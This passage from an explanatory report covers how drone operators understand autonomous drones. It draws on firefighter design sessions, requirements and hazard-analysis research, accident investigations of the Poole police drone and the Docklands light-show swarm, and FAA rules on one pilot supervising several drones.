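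This suggests using an alert or the map to direct a fleet operator to a drone, showing a few words there about the cause, and giving a fuller explanation when the operator selects the drone. The recorded search missions gave weak evidence that brief explanations are easier to follow when two drones act at once, and the FleetScape pilots had far more to follow than that.

Software could also explain the actions of several drones together. If mist fills the valley, one message that six drones have descended because of mist would replace six almost identical ones. It would also show the operator that the drones agree, which makes a fault in a single camera less likely but doesn't rule out an error in the weather model they all use. However, if five drones are in mist and the sixth has descended because it mistook a smear on its lens for mist, a combined message would hide the one report the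 operator should check, unless the display also marked how that drone's image or surroundings differed from the rest. None of these experiments tested a combined explanation that included a false report.

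## Evidence from responders, accident reports and current operations

Losing track of a drone can hurt people in real operations, but not in a simulation. Firefighters, police pilots and accident investigators know something about what operators need, and what they get wrong, in real flights. Their evidence is less controlled than an experiment, and much of it concerns drones that decide less for themselves than the one searching the river valley.

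### What firefighters asked for

Between April and September 2019, the designers of DroneResponse worked with the fire department of South Bend, Indiana, which already flew drones by hand. *The Next Generation of Human-Drone Partnerships* (Agrawal, Abraham and colleagues, 2020) describes the sessions, which involved 15 emergency responders and ten researchers. The fire chief chose people who knew drone piloting and river rescue. The responders first arranged paper maps, videos and icons into the screen layout they wanted. In later sessions, they went through scenarios on a working prototype with simulated drones, and the researchers asked them what was happening and what they wanted to be able to do.

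The researchers' first design kept a panel with every drone's status always visible, but the firefighters wanted the video of a possible victim to fill the screen. "When we find a victim we don't care about anything else", one of them said. The firefighters considered this attentional tunnelling necessary, although the researchers had just taught them that it is a design fault. In the revised design, each possible victim has a tab showing the probability that the sighting is real. A second person, a technical operator, only manages the drones.

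Most experiments on explanations put one person in front of one screen, so they don't reflect that division of labour. If somebody else is watching the fleet, the person examining a victim doesn't need to know at that moment that another drone has descended in mist.

The firefighters also asked for reasons. "Why is it flying there?" one asked about a drone in a scenario. Another wanted to know how they could tell that a drone had recognised a person in the water and not a rescuer on the bank. The researchers call this problem *enigmatic autonomy*, meaning that the operator can't interpret what a drone does because they don't know what it may do by itself. They concluded that a display should explain a drone's current permissions. They also proposed reviewing after the mission why each drone had acted as it did and with what confidence, although the firefighters hadn't discussed this directly.

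Many of the other requests were simpler. When a drone with a low battery turned back, a firefighter asked where "home" was and suggested marking it on the map. Several alarms at once prompted a request to reserve bright red for victims. A blinking timer that indicated a lost radio link puzzled people, but they agreed it was a good signal once the researchers explained it. When a drone flew off the edge of the map, the firefighters recognised a flyaway, stopped monitoring it and later admitted that they hadn't known what was happening.

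The pilots among them already understood one limitation of computer vision that worries researchers. They asked whether the person detector would work with infrared in poor light, since a victim looks different in infrared than in the training pictures. They also wanted the display to show weather conditions clearly. The researchers suggested adding, on request, a warning that drones would fly lower and more slowly in poor visibility. An operator who had read it would expect the descent in the valley.

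These were opinions about a prototype, given in meetings with the people building it. The researchers took notes instead of recording the sessions, and they acknowledge that problems such as falling out of the loop are hard to find without real drones. They report that firefighters made more design contributions after seeing cards that described common design problems, with one in the session without cards, then five and six in the two sessions with them. But the cards may not have caused the increase, because only two responders attended the first of these sessions, which used paper prototypes, while eight attended the last, which used working software.

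*Firefighters' Perceptions on Collaboration and Interaction with Autonomous Drones* (2024) draws on interviews from two field trials of a drone system that firefighters could interact with through sound, lights and a screen. But emergency scenes are noisy. *Human-Drone Interactions with Semi-Autonomous Cohorts of Collaborating Drones* reports that the South Bend responders ruled out voice commands because of sirens, constant radio traffic and the noise of the drones themselves.

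### From requests to requirements and hazards

In *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions*, Agrawal and colleagues wrote 17 questions for designers to put to the people who will use a system, because a firefighter's question about one flight doesn't tell engineers what to build. They drew the questions from five kinds of mission, including river rescue, defibrillator delivery and water sampling. Four of the questions cover when the drone must explain itself, why, what the explanation must include, and when a person might overrule the drone because of it.

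The last of these is the most useful because it connects the explanation to something the operator can do. If an operator might reverse the descent in mist because of glare, trees or a low battery, the explanation should include a video frame, the clearance above the trees and the new finishing time.

In some situations, people need to give information to the drone. In one scenario, a drone has found someone in the river and must decide whether to ask another drone to bring a flotation device, so it compares the delivery time with the expected arrival of the rescue boat. A person watching the video may see that branches would block the delivery, or that the victim is already safe on a rock. In another scenario, two drones in a canyon with poor satellite reception may have found two people or the same person twice, and a human may have to decide which.

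The paper also cites earlier research in which frequent changes in autonomy reduced operators' awareness and forced them to keep reassessing what the machines would do. That warning is relevant to designs that adjust a drone's permissions to the operator's workload. Agrawal and colleagues tested their own questions on a second mission, a building fire, by answering them from notes of earlier meetings with firefighters. They hadn't yet used the questions in live interviews or built the resulting features into working drones.

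*A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) collects 361 such requirements from 14 sources, including standards, regulations and the South Bend study. It separates information that keeps people aware of a system's state from information meant to shape a decision. The mist message could be either. If the operator only needs to know where the drone is, showing the new height on the map is enough, but if the operator is supposed to approve or reverse the descent, the display has to provide evidence for that choice. The categories also fitted 412 of 448 requirements from a separate collection, which indicates that they are broad enough but does not show that systems built using them are safer.

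*Hazard analysis for human-on-the-loop interactions in sUAS systems*, published in 2021, presents hazard trees for small drones. Each tree starts with a dangerous outcome and branches into the conditions that could lead to it. The researchers marked where a person interacts with the system, what could cause trouble there and how to reduce the danger.

A crash in the same research group's earlier work is an example of the kind of problem such an analysis has to identify. A pilot had left the throttle of a handheld controller all the way down before take-off. This had no effect while software was flying the drone, but when the pilot took over, the drone fell 30 metres and broke. No explanation of the drone's reasoning would have revealed the problem, because the reasoning was sound and the danger came from the position of the throttle. After the South Bend sessions, Agrawal and colleagues recommended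 that the software sound an alarm and prevent take-off until the handheld controls are in the right position.

Researchers checked their hazard trees against recent drone incidents and had six experts use them to find hazards in planned missions. The researchers concluded that the trees covered a wide range of uses and prompted people to think about safety. Neither test could show that teams who use the trees have fewer accidents.

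A second analysis, co-written by Andrew Drysdale of a US Army research centre, examines one operator supervising several drones. It uses System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method that treats accidents as failures of control. Analysts ask how each command could be dangerous if someone gave it wrongly, failed to give it, or gave it too early or too late. An operator who approves automated plans can create danger by approving a bad plan, or by approving a good one too late, such as after the wind has changed.

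### A police drone lost in the wind

On 19 November 2020, a six-kilogram drone hit the wall of a house in Poole, England, in a strong wind and came to rest on a balcony. Nobody was hurt. A police pilot was flying it by hand with automatic assistance, and an observer stood beside him with a second controller. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) reconstructed the flight from the data logs. The table is based on its report, *DJI Matrice M210 Version 1* (2022).

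| Time after take-off | What happened | What the pilot could see on the screen |
|---|---|---|
| 24 seconds | One of the two batteries disconnected, and the software limited how far the drone could tilt | A battery message; that battery's charge stuck at 97% |
| 48 seconds | The calculated wind reached 10 m/s | A message to fly with caution in high wind |
| 1 min 11 s | The wind reached 12 m/s, the maker's stated maximum | The same message |
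| 6 min 37 s | The drone drifted downwind at 7 mph, 552 metres away | The drone moving away on the map |
| 7 min | The drone entered its return-home mode but made no headway | Return-home apparently active, but the drone no closer |
| 8 min 28 s | The radio link failed, 806 metres away | No further data |
| 10 min 5 s | The drone began to land automatically | No further data |

A multirotor drone tilts to move through the air, so limiting its tilt also limits its speed. The maker said the limit was a safety measure for when the total charge dropped. But the user manual didn't mention it, and neither the pilot nor the police force knew it existed. The combined charge had fallen from 97% to 48% when the battery disconnected, and the controller didn't display that figure.

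The pilot thus had the wrong mental model of the drone, through no fault of his own. He switched to "Sport Mode", as his emergency procedure advised, expecting a top speed of 51 mph. The manual listed about 40 mph for that mode, and the drone was already subject to the hidden limit. Changing mode also cancelled the automatic return, which he then couldn't restart.

According to the logs, the drone had calculated the wind at 33 mph when it was drifting backwards at 7 mph, so its airspeed was only about 26 mph. The normal maximum in the manual was just under 36 mph. An unrestricted drone might have moved slowly towards home at that moment, but the wind was still rising.

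The AAIB criticised the content of the wind warning because, when the wind exceeded the maker's limit, the pilot got the same advice to fly with caution as at the lower threshold, instead of a message that the limit had been passed and that he should land as soon as possible. According to the BBC's *Dorset Police officer lost control of crashed drone, report finds*, the app also didn't display the wind speed, so he didn't know that the wind was over the limit.

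The messages were also easy to miss. They appeared for a few seconds, then moved to a list, where the pilot said they stayed for "seconds rather than minutes". None made a sound. The maker told investigators that the first message had included advice to land soon to check the battery, but the pilot didn't remember that much detail. He said he had to spend more time looking at the drone than at the screen. At 500 metres he could learn little by looking at the drone, because it appeared about as large as a 0.4 by 0.3 millimetre rectangle on a page held at reading distance.

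The police force later switched to a newer model that won't take off unless a clip holds its batteries in place. It keeps missed warnings behind a bell icon and shows the wind speed during flight. The force trained its pilots to watch the wind speed.

### A wind reading that nobody used

In 2023, a drone crew in Melbourne didn't know that their screen showed the wind speed. On the evening of 14 July, two pilots launched 500 drones for a light show over the harbour at Docklands. Each drone followed timed waypoints and could return, land or shut down automatically in certain emergencies. The wind overwhelmed the drones within two minutes, and 427 ended up in the water. The crew's computer had recorded its own screen and the sound around it for 50 minutes before the launch and throughout the flight, which gave Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) investigators an unusual advantage. This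 account follows the ATSB's *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025).

The drones' wind limit was 8 m/s. Thirteen minutes before the launch, a handheld meter on the ground read 7 m/s. The pilot in command said the wind was probably stronger at the height of the show. The copilot replied that it was only gusting, and the crew took no more readings. The company's wind plan allowed for sending up a single drone to measure the wind, but neither pilot knew the plan was attached to the event papers.

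Once the drones were airborne, their software estimated the wind from their tilt and motor speed, and the computer displayed the highest value in the top right corner of the screen. This value was 8 m/s ten seconds after the launch command and 9.9 m/s ten seconds later. About 35 seconds after that, the swarm began to move automatically towards the show area, where the reading climbed to 18.5 m/s. No colour, sound or vibration signalled when the wind passed the limit.

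By the time the reading was 9.9 m/s, 85 drones had error notices. Those visible on the recording all meant that a drone was more than 0.8 metres from its planned position, which normally required only monitoring. The crew saw the notices but, according to the ATSB, didn't connect them with the wind. The display made the connection harder to see by showing the effects of one cause as dozens of separate faults.

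The pilot ordered the swarm to hold position. The first attempt failed because no drones were selected, but five seconds later the command reached every drone that was still connected. The motors couldn't provide enough lift to hold the drones in position in that wind. When the computer lost contact, the screen still showed the letter for "hold position" beside most of the drones, although they were sinking towards the harbour.

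The ATSB didn't count the lack of a wind alert as a contributing factor. The pilots were unaware of the wind display, so an alert would have had to draw their attention to it and make clear that the limit had been exceeded. Because no such alert existed, the investigators couldn't determine whether it would have worked. They still classified its absence as a safety issue and recommended that the manufacturer add one. The manufacturer said it was considering this.

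The factors that the ATSB did count include the pilots not knowing about the wind display and several problems before take-off. A software update had added the display three months earlier, and the company gave its pilots practice flights with the update but no formal training. At least one other pilot in the company knew about the display. The pilot in command spent 18 of the last 30 minutes before take-off moving the show's flight path to avoid a boat's mast, which would have taken someone familiar with the software about five minutes. The pilot in command also did some of the copilot's work because the copilot was out of practice.

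The crew was under pressure to fly because the port had closed the harbour for only 15 minutes, the client wanted an answer and the company's new executives had travelled to watch. The copilot was the company's chief remote pilot and outranked the person legally in charge of the flight. The South Bend design relied on having a second person, but that helped little here because the copilot's duties after launch were to watch the sky and the swarm, not the screen.

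Since the accident, the company requires two fully approved pilots at every show, flies single drones to test the wind, uses fixed points for deciding whether to continue, and limits interruptions before the launch. The ATSB also recommended a process to ensure that all pilots understand software changes before flying with them.

The AAIB investigated an accident in Brixton, London, in January 2018, in which a drone couldn't hold its position in winds above its stated limits. The position warning and the automatic attempt to return home together triggered a software error, which made the drone start landing away from its home position. It lost its radio link on the way down and hit a tree.

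### How often operators go wrong

Accident investigations uncover causes that researchers didn't think to include in experiments, such as an undocumented speed limit, a software update or a copilot who outranks the pilot. They can't measure how often operators catch problems, because they begin only after something has gone wrong. They leave out, for example, the police pilots who saw the advice to fly with caution and landed immediately.

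Logs of ordinary missions give a better idea of how common mistakes are. Murphy, Manzini and Peres examined records from the first four days of small-drone flights after Hurricane Ian and found that only three of the 34 missions were free of human error. They counted preparing and labelling images for the incident command as part of a mission, so an error isn't necessarily a misunderstanding of what a drone was doing. Still, studies that give attentive students one task probably underestimate how error-prone real flights are.

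Investigations also can't show what would have happened with a different display. The Docklands pilots said they would have ended the show if they had noticed that the wind was over the limit. They may be right, but the pilot in command had already launched with a ground reading close to the limit while expecting stronger wind higher up, and so had gone ahead despite a known danger. The recording captured the screen and what the crew said, but not where they were looking.

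The two main cases support narrower conclusions. In Poole, the pilot lacked information he needed, although the drone's software already had it. In Docklands, the information was on the screen, but the crew had never learned to look for it. Adding wind speed to the display addresses the problem in Poole but not the one in Docklands.

### One pilot and several drones

Operators are supervising more drones at once in ordinary work. Part 107, the standard US rules for small drones, bars one person from piloting more than one drone at a time without a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). News reports describe approvals that let one police pilot oversee up to four drones, and delivery pilots who watch about ten. NASA has brought regulators and companies together in a working group on *m:N operations*, in which m people supervise N aircraft.

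These figures show what regulators permit and companies do, not how much the pilots know about each drone. In FleetScape, awareness had already dropped sharply at ten drones. A delivery drone on a fixed route may need far less attention than those drones did, while four police drones at separate emergencies could need more.

In the extreme case of Docklands, two people were responsible for 500 drones. The company's manual allowed this, but Australia's regulator had approved only one of the two people to command a swarm. The ratio was workable as long as every drone followed its programme. When the wind affected the whole swarm at once, the pilot tried to bring back the worst-affected drones one by one while hundreds of others were failing. Fan-out calculations are of little help in understanding an event in which so many drones fail together.

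In August 2025, the FAA proposed Part 108, a set of rules for routine flights beyond the operator's sight. The proposal would shift some responsibility from individual licensed pilots to the company. An operations supervisor would be in charge of the whole operation, and flight coordinators would watch the drones and intervene when necessary. The drones would be highly automated, with simplified controls. An executive order two months earlier had called for a final rule within 240 days. The final requirements may differ from the proposal.

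Making the company responsible would fit what went wrong at Docklands, where a single pilot could hardly have known which features of a new program they hadn't been told about. The case for simplified controls is less clear. Having fewer switches to set wrongly might have prevented the throttle crash, but the person on the ground would have only a few commands, such as hold, return and land, and couldn't fly the drone out of trouble by hand. They would then need to know whether the drone could still carry out each command. In Poole a drone accepted a command to return, and at Docklands hundreds of drones accepted a command to hold, when the wind was too strong for them to carry out the commands.
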